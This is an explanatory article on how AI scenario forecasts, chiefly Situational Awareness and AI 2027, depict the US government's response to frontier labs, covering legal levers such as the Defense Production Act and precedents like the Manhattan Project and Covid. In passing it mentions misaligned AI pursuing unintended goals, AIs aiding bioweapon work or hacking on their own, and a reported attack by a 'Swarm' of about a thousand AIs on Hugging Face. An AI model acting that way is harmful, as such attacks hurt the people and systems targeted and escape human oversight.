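# How AI scenario forecasts model the response of the United States government

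## What these forecasts are and what the US government can do to an AI company

A narrative forecast is a prediction about artificial intelligence told as a story, with dated events, the people and institutions involved, and the decisions they make. Several have been widely read since 2024. Most concern the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people do, or of superintelligence, an AI much better than the best humans at every intellectual task. The companies that build the most capable models, known as frontier labs, are mostly American, so the US government appears in nearly all of these stories.

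A probability estimate answers one question with a number, for instance a 30% chance that Washington takes control of a lab by 2030, without describing how that would happen. A narrative forecast describes the steps, and every added detail makes the whole story less likely. If a story has ten steps, and each is 80% likely given the steps before it, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. A reader who takes such a story as the expected future will be overconfident. But the story lets readers check whether its details fit together, including who would give the order, under which law, and what the company would do next.

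The best-known example is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, in which AI surpasses all humans at all tasks during 2027. Its authors later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, but that their median estimates were somewhat later. They also thought progress during 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than in the story.

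### The forecasts and their purposes

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. It predicts a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 and also argues for one, so readers have to separate its forecasts from its recommendations. *Soft Nationalization*, which the research group Convergence Analysis published later that year, is closer to a policy analysis than a story. It predicts that the government will gradually gain control of private labs through many partial powers, without taking ownership.

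Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote *AI 2027*, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text. They say they aimed for predictive accuracy and do not recommend the scenario. They wrote it one period at a time, scrapped the result and started again, drawing on comments from more than 100 people and about 25 tabletop exercises (role-played simulations in which participants decide for governments, companies and AIs). It has two endings. They wrote the second to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises, so it is slightly less of a pure prediction than the first. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which centers on a deal between the United States and China, is titled as a plan. The government it depicts should therefore be judged mainly on whether it could act as described, and secondarily on whether it will.

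Some scenario writers avoid prediction. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, calls its AI scenarios "not predictive". Its staff took nine yes-or-no questions about the future, such as whether AI can speed up AI research threefold, which gives 512 possible combinations of answers. They threw out those they judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten types.

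### Four choices about the state

A forecast that leaves out the US government still implies that Washington will do nothing while a private company builds superintelligence. This is a strong claim, and readers can easily miss it because no event in the story draws attention to it.

*AI 2027* comes close to this in its early chapters. The government stays mostly in the background until the end of 2026. OpenBrain, the fictional leading American lab, assures officials that its model will refuse malicious requests, and the Pentagon expands its contracts with the company, though its own procurement process slows it down. The AI Futures Project gives the reason on its *About Us* page, where it calls major government intervention unlikely before someone builds an automated research engineer. The Centre for Future Generations made nearly the same assumption. It discarded every combination with a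 US-China AI arms race but no automated AI research, because it judged that AI would probably not become a national security priority without the gains from such automation.

That assumption is open to some doubt. In February 2026 the Secretary of Defense threatened to use a compulsory production law against Anthropic in a dispute over the terms of a military contract. A threat is not a major intervention, but it shows that officials may use strong powers over matters that have little to do with automated research.

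Every forecast of this kind makes four choices about the state, whether or not its authors spell them out:

- when the government acts, both by the calendar and relative to the progress of AI
- what triggers the action, such as a theft, an accident or a demonstration of a new capability
- which lever it uses, meaning the legal or practical power it applies to a company
- who inside the government decides

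The choices constrain one another. Some emergency powers require a foreign threat, so the government could use them after a theft by Chinese spies but not after a purely domestic accident. Congress needs time to pass a new statute, while the president can issue an order in a day, though a judge may review it within the week.

The AI Futures Project's own exercises show that these choices can vary widely even when the starting situation is the same. The group has run its exercise more than 30 times, always starting in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. In some games, the players' governments fail to respond to what follows and cede power to the leading company. Others have ended in a world war. The published scenario is one of the possible outcomes, and the players, who have included lab researchers, congressional staff and journalists,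 were guessing how a President would behave.

### Who can act

Most of the statutes described below give powers to the President, who can delegate many of them. The White House staff includes the Office of Science and Technology Policy. The National Security Council brings together the heads of the security departments and prepares decisions on defense and foreign affairs. In September 2026 the White House issued an executive order on AI and a voluntary accord with the industry. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the Vice President praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence", a much wider sense of the term than the one defined above.

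The Pentagon, which the Trump administration renamed the Department of War in 2025, is a large customer of the labs and can use that position to punish them. The intelligence agencies would probably be the first to learn that a foreign state had stolen a model. A June 2026 memo directed the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to build "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier AI companies, according to *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

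Technical judgment is supposed to come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. It tests advanced models, largely with the companies' cooperation. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, found that expertise in advanced AI remained concentrated in a handful of companies and that the government was "playing catch-up". It recommended that CAISI become the lead agency on AI risks and that a working group under the science office and the National Security Council coordinate the rest. A forecast in which officials quickly understand a new capability therefore has to explain who told them about it.

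Congress writes the laws, provides the money and decides whether to renew expiring powers. The courts act when someone sues, and they can suspend an order within days. Both are slower to start than the President, which may be why dramatic stories tend to give them smaller roles.

### Contracts, clearances and exports

A contract is the mildest tool, and officials already use it. The government can offer a lab money, computing facilities or access to secret work if the lab accepts certain conditions. The Pentagon often does this through an other transaction agreement (OTA), a flexible contract outside the normal procurement rules, which it can use for research and prototypes and then extend into production. A company can refuse such offers, but refusing can have consequences. Lawfare, a journal of national security law, described how the Pentagon told its departments in January 2026 to put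 "any lawful use" language into all AI contracts, and later designated Anthropic, which had resisted, a supply chain risk.

Security clearances give the government a strong say over which employees may continue a lab's work once that work is classified. Nobody may handle classified information without a clearance, and the Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that nobody has a right to one. But clearances give the government no power over unclassified research, and they matter only after a lab has accepted classified work.

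Export controls let the Commerce Department require a license before certain goods or technologies leave the country or reach foreign nationals inside it. They can cover advanced chips and, in principle, model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They mostly don't cover what a company does within the United States with its American staff.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024) examined whether powers like these could provide real oversight. It rated several as promising, including export rules, conditions on federal funding, emergency economic powers and the Defense Production Act, but concluded that a robust regime would almost certainly need new legislation.

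### The Defense Production Act

Forecasters and officials mention the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950 more than any other law because it allows the President to direct private industry for national defense. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes the DPA's three surviving parts. Title I covers compulsory orders; Title III covers loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production; and Title VII contains definitions and miscellaneous powers, including the power to gather information.

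*What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Title I of the act gives the government two powers that differ greatly in strength. The first is the priority order, which puts the government at the front of the queue for something a company already sells. An AI lab would have to give the government the same model everyone else gets, but sooner. Agencies use this power regularly, and its legality is settled.

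The second is the power to make a company accept a contract and to allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions the President thinks necessary. The government rationed copper and aluminum this way during the Korean War. It has rarely used the allocation power since, so the courts have had few chances to define its limits. To control the distribution of a material, the President must also find that it is scarce and essential to defense, and that meeting defense needs any other way would seriously disrupt the civilian market.

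How far these powers apply to an AI model depends on what the government demands. If it wants an existing model without the company's restrictions on use, officials can argue that the product is unchanged and only the terms of sale differ. The company can answer that the restrictions are part of the product and that it sells no version without them. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation language somewhat favors the government. A demand that the company retrain the model to remove its safeguards looks much more like an order for a new product. The statute does not clearly authorize such orders, and the default regulation lets a company reject an order for an item it does not supply. Forced retraining might also violate the First Amendment if training a model counts as expression.

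A company would probably obey a government order under protest, because disobedience carries criminal penalties. It would also immediately ask a court for a restraining order. But officials may never need to issue their order, because the company may give way first if the threat is credible enough. Legal uncertainty can help the government here as much as the company. A forecast in which the White House "invokes the DPA" and the lab simply complies leaves all of this out, though compliance is one plausible outcome.

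President Biden's 2023 order on AI used the information power in Title VII of the Defense Production Act to make developers report on their training runs, safety tests and protection of model weights. Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, argued that this exceeded the Act, whose purpose is to secure supplies of tangible goods in a crisis. President Trump rescinded the order, so no court settled the point.

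Mehra's reading may be legally correct, but it poorly predicts what presidents do. The statutory definition of national defense includes energy production and the protection of critical infrastructure, and administrations have applied the Act broadly. Biden invoked it for baby formula. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes $42 million for a gas pipeline and up to $425 million for coal plants, out of a $1 billion fund. Sums of this size can rescue a pipeline but would hardly influence a frontier lab. Egan and colleagues put the expected AI spending of four technology companies at up to $320 billion in 2025 alone. The Act's compulsory powers therefore matter more for AI companies than its subsidies.

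Most of the Act also expires unless Congress renews it, and it lapsed in October and November 2025. During a lapse, agencies cannot place new priority-rated contracts, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. A stopgap funding law in September 2026 extended the Act to December 11, 2026, according to the American Subcontractors Association's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*. A House bill would extend the Act to 2031 but limit the Title I priority powers to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, but the Senate had no companion bill as of August. Any scenario with a DPA order in 2027 or later therefore depends on Congress renewing the Act and leaving Title I broad enough to allow the order.

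### Emergency powers, shares and seizure

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the President block transactions and freeze property after declaring an emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad. It is easier to use against foreign investors, customers and thieves than against an American lab with American owners. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in 2026 when it struck down the core of the administration's emergency tariffs. Rozenshtein connects that ruling with the major questions doctrine, under which courts doubt claims of vast power based on vague statutes, and expects courts to be similarly skeptical of an ambitious use of the DPA.

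The government can also become a shareholder. In August 2025 it acquired about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel, largely by converting promised grants into stock. The company ordinarily has to agree to such a deal, and the deal's terms determine the government's voting and information rights, which may be few.

Seizing a company outright is the strongest measure the government could try, but it has the least legal support. The original DPA included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay just compensation, and investors value the leading labs at hundreds of billions of dollars. A President who tried to seize a lab without authority from Congress would also face limits that the courts set during the Korean War.

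In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, a former frontier-lab engineer who writes as jhallard (2026) argues that current law is a poor guide to what the government can do, because a sufficiently motivated government can rewrite the law, invoke emergency powers and take what it considers vital to defense. This is probably right over several years, so forecasts set in the 2030s can rely on it. It is much less useful for forecasts in which the decisive events take a few months, because new law needs votes in Congress and an emergency order has to survive its first weeks in court.

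## Situational Awareness (2024): a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028

Aschenbrenner forecasts the US government's response in one chapter of *Situational Awareness*, *IV. The Project*. He expects the government to pay little attention to AGI for a while and then abruptly take charge of it, so that "some form of government AGI project", which he calls The Project, exists by 2027 or 2028. His forecast is a sequence of events, most of which change what officials believe, and the government acts decisively only at the end.

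### From capability leaps to The Project

The sequence starts with jumps in AI capability. In June 2024, Aschenbrenner expected the next shocking jumps in 2025 or 2026, when AI would beat people with PhDs at solving problems and earn large technology companies more than $100 billion a year. By 2027 or 2028, he expected AI agents to work as "drop-in remote workers" and start to automate software engineering and other office jobs widely.

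As these results come in, leading scientists, executives and officials gradually agree that AGI is close. During this period, the first "genuinely terrifying" demonstrations appear, such as an AI that helps novices make biological weapons or one that hacks critical systems on its own. The discovery that Chinese spies have infiltrated American labs may add to the alarm. Around 2026 or 2027, the mood in Washington turns somber, and people in the Pentagon and in closed congressional briefings begin to ask whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AGI. By "late 26/27/28" The Project is under way. An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly improve their successors, follows in 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence by 2030.

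Aschenbrenner leaves the form of The Project fairly open. The military might employ the researchers directly, but he expects "a more suave orchestration", in which the labs might work with the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or enter a joint venture with the government and the big cloud computing companies. The labs would merge more or less "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), much as they made safety commitments to the White House in 2023. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure location, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and democratic countries would form a coalition. In a footnote, he suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's key officials.

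*Situational Awareness* is specific about when the government acts and offers several possible triggers. The government acts mostly through contracts and appropriations, though the word "voluntarily" implies some pressure as well. The paper gives very little detail about who decides. The actor is usually "the USG" or "the national security state", and no office within either one gives the order.

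Because the essay leaves the project's form open, its forecast is also hard to prove wrong. If a defense contract with a frontier lab is enough, The Project arrived early. Dubach (2026) notes in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of the essay's predictions, that Anthropic signed one worth $200 million. The forecast is much bolder if The Project requires merged labs, a secure site and trillions of dollars from Congress. This reading fits the text better, because Aschenbrenner puts the government "at the helm" and compares the effort to building the atomic bomb.

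### Does the need for a project predict one?

Aschenbrenner says his main claim, that The Project will happen whether or not anyone likes it, is descriptive. But he also recommends it, and his four supporting arguments mostly show why the country would need a government project. To support a prediction, he also has to show that officials will notice the need in time and prefer a government project to cheaper remedies.

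Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* argues that a private company probably cannot protect its model weights once Chinese intelligence makes stealing them its top priority. Protection would require extreme vetting, constant monitoring, guarded data centers and work inside a SCIF, a facility built to keep classified information from leaking. He expects the government to act once the infiltration comes to light, because every member of Congress will then have a strong opinion about it. Axios's *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes his warning that key AGI breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months.

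The best public support for this argument is *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a report from the consultancy Gladstone AI. After a year of work and more than 100 interviews, Harris and Harris concluded that Chinese intelligence had almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. In an earlier investigation, lab insiders had told them that foreign states were regularly stealing leading model weights. These allegations strengthen the case that the labs need help, but they weaken the prediction somewhat, because they were public by 2025 and Washington did not take over the labs. Legislators may not have really absorbed them. A former Pentagon innovation official told Harris and Harris that if legislators knew how compromised one lab might be, they would want to move the most sensitive research out of such companies. Even so, the government could send counterintelligence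 officers to several separate companies and vet their employees without merging any of them.

The second argument concerns the chain of command. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to be the most powerful military weapon, at least at first, and thinks no chief executive should control it alone, because one who did might be able to overthrow the government. He would rather rely on courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders than on AI labs' special governance structures, which he says failed their first test. Dubach takes this to mean OpenAI's crisis in November 2023, when the board fired Sam Altman and reinstated him within five days.

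*Situational Awareness* gives some reason to expect a government project, because governments do not like private citizens to command decisive weapons, and officials can object to that without any theory of AI. But American companies already build most American weapons, and the government controls their use by buying them. The same objection could therefore lead Washington to restrict who may use an AI system while leaving its development to private companies.

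The nuclear comparison is also awkward for anyone who wants checks on power, because the President alone decides whether to launch American nuclear weapons. Gibbons (2026) makes this point in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* and notes that some members of Congress have proposed laws to limit this authority. Harris and Harris want mechanisms "analogous to the nuclear chain of command" so that no single person can wield superintelligence unchecked, but a faithful copy of the nuclear system would give that power to one person.

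The safety argument is almost entirely a recommendation. Competing companies have reasons to cut corners. The country may want to use part of its lead to solve safety problems, which is difficult unless the companies coordinate, and Aschenbrenner expects ordinary regulation to be too slow when the situation changes every week. These points may be true and still not persuade any official. A government that launched a project to beat China might also be less willing to pause than a nervous company.

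Aschenbrenner's last argument is that only a state can stabilize the international situation, by defending data centers against attack, leading a coalition of allies and enforcing limits on the spread of superintelligence. Rivalry with China gives officials a motive to act, so this argument has some value as a prediction. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI, also treats a US national project as likely in its research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). But the agenda describes a gradual path, in which the government first helps with lab security, funds infrastructure and tightens export controls, and perhaps takes over development later. MIRI's researchers expect the project to alarm other countries. China might join the race in earnest or threaten sabotage, in which case the project would cause some of the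 instability that Aschenbrenner wants it to manage.

All four arguments rest on a simpler intuition that federal officials would obviously step in if a lab built superintelligence tomorrow. They probably would, but Aschenbrenner concedes that the government may not understand what is happening until the middle of an intelligence explosion. By then a company would already have the system, and there would be little left for a government project to build. The intuition is a good reason to expect the government to intervene eventually, but a much weaker reason to expect it to do so in 2027 or 2028, because the timing depends on how fast AI improves and how quickly officials change their minds.

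### Proposals and designs

Five months after the essay appeared, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress but has no power to act itself, called for something similar. All 12 of its members approved the *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), whose first recommendation is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The report defines AGI as AI that is at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains and better than the sharpest minds at every task, though the second half of that definition describes superintelligence.

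The recommendation is milder than its name suggests. Congress would authorize and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and AI, cloud and data center companies. The Secretary of Defense would give AI-related items a "DX" rating, the highest priority for orders under the Defense Production Act. Neither measure would merge the labs or put an official in charge of them, and the recommendation includes no safety requirements.

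Martina and Tong (2024) of Reuters reported that the commission stressed public-private partnerships but gave no specific investment strategy. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir, told them that China was racing toward AGI. The Obsolete Newsletter, written by a freelance journalist, called the evidence for the proposal "threadbare". By February 2025, Axios (2025) found broad support in both parties for outcompeting China, but the administration and Congress preferred a light touch with the industry. Congress had not created the program by December 2026. The commission's next annual report urged lawmakers to start an initiative to stay ahead of China in quantum technology and AI, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025).

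Gladstone's report describes in more detail how a project would work. Harris and Harris predict that if the United States launches one, it will recognize the need abruptly and regret having had so little time to plan. Their main practical worry is that American data centers rely on Chinese components, some of which could be used for surveillance or sabotage, and that moving production home would take years. They wanted work on a secure data center to begin within months and recommended several measures that would be useful even without a national project. If their lead times are right, a project that began in 2027 would have to wait for secure facilities or do its most sensitive work in insecure ones. In Aschenbrenner's scenario, workers complete a trillion-dollar computing cluster in record time, but he doesn't explain how they would get around this problem.

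Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, asks how to make a centralized project less dangerous, without taking a position on whether one is likely or desirable. The central proposal is a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to approve or refuse major steps, such as training a new model. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and a formal channel would protect dissenters. Urgent warnings would travel through something like CRITIC, the government's system for time-sensitive intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one. A separate division would plan for crises such as stolen model weights or an internal power grab.

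The design assumes that leaders would keep the option of abandoning the race if safety proved too hard. That may be the hardest feature to preserve, since the project would probably exist to beat rivals. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the government could use the Defense Production Act to claim so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. The paper acknowledges that the legality of this is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

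MIRI's researchers doubt that good design would be enough. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists seven ways a national project could fail:

- the American lead is too small
- dangerous capabilities spread to terrorists or rogue states
- the race leads to war
- hardware or software limits stop progress
- the AI systems turn out to be misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their developers did not intend
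- the lead never becomes a decisive advantage
- governance fails, for instance through an authoritarian power grab

A board with binding authority might help with the last and with misalignment. It would do little about a war.

### Objections to the forecast

The earliest detailed criticism concerned the technology. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, published in Lawfare, Kannegieter (2024) argued that "AGI by 2027" took on faith that models could reason, that training data would not run out, and that researchers would stop models from inventing facts. Kannegieter cited a set of abstract puzzles on which the best model scored 43% and people averaged 84%. Later progress has weakened these doubts. Within months of the essay, OpenAI released a model that reasons at length before answering. Dubach reports that the best score on a test of graduate-level science was about 60% when Aschenbrenner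 wrote and 94.3% in 2026.

Kannegieter also argued, independently of those test scores, that leaders who believe a contest for survival will end within three years can justify nearly anything, including nationalizing the labs. With ten more years, they could develop safety methods and build some trust between governments. Aschenbrenner can reply that the urgency is real if his dates are right. Better models strengthen that reply, but they do not show that a national project is the right response.

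A deeper objection comes from securitization theory in international relations, which holds that an issue becomes a security issue only when someone with authority presents it as a threat to survival and the relevant audience agrees. People then accept measures they would normally reject. Critics who apply the theory to *Situational Awareness* argue that when Aschenbrenner tells officials that AGI is above all a matter of national security, he is helping to make it one, not just describing it.

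These critics also think the framing is dangerous. They draw on a 2023 doctoral thesis by the political scientist Nathan Sears, who studied ten threats to all of humanity, including nuclear weapons, ozone depletion and climate change. Sears found that great powers tended to fail to address such threats when each treated them as a matter of its own national security instead of a shared danger. This finding bears on Aschenbrenner's safety argument. He wants the United States to be far enough ahead of China that it can slow down at the critical moment, but a government that believes its survival depends on winning may never feel far enough ahead to do so.

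There is some evidence that the language spread. Harris and Harris credit Aschenbrenner with bringing the idea of a Manhattan Project for superintelligence into the mainstream, and Gibbons notes that the Secretary of Energy called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. But two and a half years of such language have not produced The Project, which counts against both the forecast and the simple view that it is a self-fulfilling prophecy. Defenders of the forecast can fairly say that an AI with real military uses would attract the security agencies regardless of what anyone wrote about it. The critics are still right about the word "inevitable", because security agencies with a strong interest in a technology can respond with export controls, contracts or a treaty rather than a government project.

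Aschenbrenner himself doubts the government's competence. He expects it to be "incredibly late and hamfisted", as he thinks it was with the atomic bomb and Covid, and he is not confident that a government project would make good safety decisions. He argues that startups would do worse. This is a reasonable argument for recommending The Project, though he offers little evidence for the comparison. But a clumsy government could also miss the dates he predicts. He assumes that it will make up for the delay with a sudden and enormous effort.

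### The dated steps by December 2026

| Step | Aschenbrenner's date | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms PhDs at problem-solving | 2025/26 | Occurred |
| AI agents widely automate software engineering | 2027/28 | Well advanced at the leading labs |
| Frightening demonstrations | Before The Project | At least one |
| Somber mood in Washington | 2026/27 | Partial |
| Labs merge and core researchers move to a secure site | Late 2026 to 2028 | Not occurred |
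| Congress appropriates trillions | Late 2026 to 2028 | Not occurred |
| Democratic countries form a coalition to build AGI | With The Project | Not occurred |

The technical and economic steps have mostly come true. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) quotes a New Yorker profile that credits Aschenbrenner with predicting that AI would outperform PhDs, that Chinese spies would target AI companies and that spending on AI infrastructure would rival the US defense budget. At a Senate hearing on September 30, 2026, Kokotajlo testified that AIs write almost all the code at companies like Anthropic and OpenAI. His published statement, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (2026), also describes an attack on the AI company Hugging Face by a "Swarm" of about a thousand AIs. The attack is close to the autonomous hacking Aschenbrenner had in mind.

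The mood in Washington is harder to judge. Senators were worried enough to hold such hearings. In October the President announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the Director of National Intelligence, with the Vice President and the Treasury Secretary among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). But the administration's public tone was celebratory. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the renaming of AI announced "The Era of Super Intelligence", and a government website, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, says the country is in a race and intends to win.

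That website prominently features the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 in language that recalled the Manhattan Project. The Energy Department leads the mission, which aims to use AI to speed up scientific research. It is the closest Washington has come to The Project, but it still falls far short, and the labs remain separate, competing companies. Stan (2026), in *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*, reports that agencies committed just over $5 billion to it across 278 projects, about half a percent of $1 trillion.

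On security, policy partly moved in the opposite direction, with steps that a government preparing to lock down AGI would be unlikely to take. Dubach describes how the administration scrapped a Biden-era rule on chip exports in May 2025, approved large chip sales to the Gulf and, that December, announced that Nvidia could sell advanced chips to China in return for a 25% cut of the revenue.

Private funding may explain part of the gap. Aschenbrenner thought Congress would probably have to be involved because the investment would run to trillions, but private investors have paid for the buildout so far. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, published in The New Atlantis, calculates that the Manhattan and Apollo projects at their peaks took a share of GDP that would now be about $100 billion a year, roughly what the backers of Stargate, OpenAI's private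 data center venture, had committed annually. The private spending that Aschenbrenner accurately forecast thus removed one of his main reasons for expecting Congress to be involved.

None of Aschenbrenner's deadlines for The Project has passed, since "late 26/27/28" runs to the end of 2028. *AI Is Now Building Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Aschenbrenner, whose hedge fund profits if AI advances quickly, told investors in November 2026 that 2027 could bring three years of AI progress in one. Faster progress would strengthen the triggers he described, but it would also shorten the roughly two years officials have to bring rival companies together, find the money and build a secure site.

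## The Manhattan Project, Covid and other precedents used to predict Washington

No government has yet had to respond to AGI, so forecasters reason from earlier emergencies. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner relies mainly on the atomic bomb program of the Second World War and the Covid pandemic of 2020. He argues that in both cases the United States seemed "asleep at the wheel" and then moved with enormous force. Other writers look to the Moon landings, defense contractors, or the occasions when Washington took over private companies. The cases differ a good deal in how long the government took, how much it spent and what became of the companies involved.

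### The Manhattan Project

In August 1939 Albert Einstein, with help from the physicist Leo Szilard, wrote to President Roosevelt that uranium might make "extremely powerful bombs" possible. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), the Energy Department's official history, describes a quick but cautious response. An adviser presented the letter to Roosevelt on October 11, and a new Advisory Committee on Uranium first met ten days later. In February 1940 the government provided its first funding, $6,000 for Enrico Fermi's experiments at Columbia University. The department's *Committee on Uranium* adds that the Army and Navy shared the cost, and that the committee would proceed only "a step or two at a time".

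In July 1941 a British committee, codenamed MAUD, reported that about ten kilograms of uranium-235 would make a bomb that existing aircraft could carry, perhaps within two years. Aschenbrenner says the American Uranium Committee ignored the British findings for months, until a full-scale effort began in December. In Gosling's account, Vannevar Bush, who ran Roosevelt's science office, set to work as soon as he saw the draft and took the findings to the President on October 9. Both may be right, since Aschenbrenner is describing the committee and Gosling the man above it. But Gosling's version suggests a different kind of trigger, a credible technical estimate that reached someone with direct access to the President and moved the program forward two months before the attack on Pearl Harbor.

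The government also changed course less sharply in December 1941 than the analogy requires. Bush took direct control of the program, and his committee gave the physicist Ernest Lawrence $400,000. The Army took over the large-scale work in June 1942. Roosevelt gave final approval to build a bomb only in December 1942, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). At that point Bush guessed that the project would cost $400 million. According to the historian Wellerstein's *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (2013), it cost about $2 billion and employed around 125,000 people at its peak.

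The budget could grow fivefold without a public argument because almost nobody in Congress knew about it. Bush told Roosevelt that defending the project before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous" to secrecy, so the early money came from the President's discretionary funds. Aschenbrenner does not want to repeat this, and remarks that even the Vice President did not know about the project. That is wrong about Henry Wallace, whom officials briefed in July 1941 and who sat on the small group that set uranium policy. The secrecy failed at its main long-term task, because Soviet spies penetrated the project deeply. This weakens the argument that only a government project can keep AGI from foreign intelligence. Private labs probably leak even more, as Aschenbrenner can reply, but the Army's record doesn't suggest that a secure site would be enough.

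Martin and Halina (2019), in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, point out other unusual conditions: physicists had done most of the basic science before 1942, refugees from Europe had concentrated the experts in one country, and everyone feared a Nazi bomb. They also argued that a crash program for AI would be a risky investment because researchers did not understand the principles of intelligence. That objection is weaker now, since the labs have made very fast progress without that understanding.

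Their point that AGI is a less clearly defined goal than the bomb has held up better. Everyone on the Manhattan Project knew it had succeeded after the first test explosion, whereas researchers do not agree on what would count as AGI. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) similarly predicts no single moment when AI begins to improve itself. The decisive moment could therefore be well past while officials still argue about whether it has come.

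### Covid

On January 31, 2020, the Trump administration declared a public health emergency and barred foreign nationals who had recently traveled in China. It then did little for about four weeks, a period that Brookings' *The federal government's coronavirus response* (2020) calls "a lost month". The President told governors on February 10 that the country was "in great shape", and on February 27 predicted that the 15 known cases would soon be "close to zero".

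The government reversed course in 32 days. On February 24 the White House asked Congress for $2.5 billion. On March 27 the President signed the CARES Act, a relief law worth $2.2 trillion, almost 900 times as much. The American Action Forum's *The International Response to COVID-19* puts the package at 10% of GDP, close to Aschenbrenner's figure. In March the President also declared a national emergency, invoked the Defense Production Act and used it to direct General Motors to make ventilators.

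Aschenbrenner expects the government to respond late but dramatically, and the Covid response in 2020 supports this much better for spending than for technical work. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent out faulty test kits in early February, and federal rules then obstructed the alternatives for at least two weeks. By the end of the month, the agency had counted only about 4,000 tests nationwide. Congress, by contrast, knew how to send payments to households and firms. A project to build AGI would be more like the testing program, in which officials had to understand a technology and produce something that worked.

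The states, not Washington, issued the stay-at-home orders during Covid, 30 of them by March 30, 2020. The National Basketball Association suspended its games before the President declared a national emergency. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Evaluating the Effects of the Economic Response to COVID-19* (2020) attributed at least two thirds of the increase in protective behavior to voluntary decisions and the administration's encouragement of them. The council is part of the White House and had reasons to prefer that conclusion, but the dates show that much of the response came from outside the federal government.

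During Covid, officials could also watch the case count. Confirmed American cases passed 100 on March 5, 1,000 on March 11, 10,000 on March 18 and 100,000 on March 27. There is no similar count of people harmed by AI. The fall in the stock market was also a clear signal, with the S&P 500 losing about a third of its value between February 19 and March 23. Aschenbrenner expects soaring AI stocks to focus attention in the same way, but investors ask for government help when they are losing money and usually oppose intervention when they are making it.

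### Using the precedents as a timetable

Einstein's letter and the reorganization of December 1941 were 28 months apart. To apply that interval to AI, a forecaster has to decide which event corresponds to the letter. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is one candidate, because it made officials notice language models. *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, is arguably more like the letter, since Aschenbrenner also warned of a foreign rival and wanted the government to act. A third candidate is Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to restrict access to its Mythos model because of the model's hacking ability.

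The end point is just as debatable. Roosevelt's final approval in December 1942 came 40 months after Einstein's letter. In 2020, the CARES Act became law 66 days after the first confirmed American Covid case.

| Starting event | Plus 28 months (bomb program reorganized) | Plus 40 months (final approval of the bomb) | Plus 66 days (Covid) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | March 2025 | March 2026 | Early 2023 |
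| *Situational Awareness*, June 2024 | October 2026 | October 2027 | August 2024 |
| Mythos, April 2026 | August 2028 | August 2029 | June 2026 |

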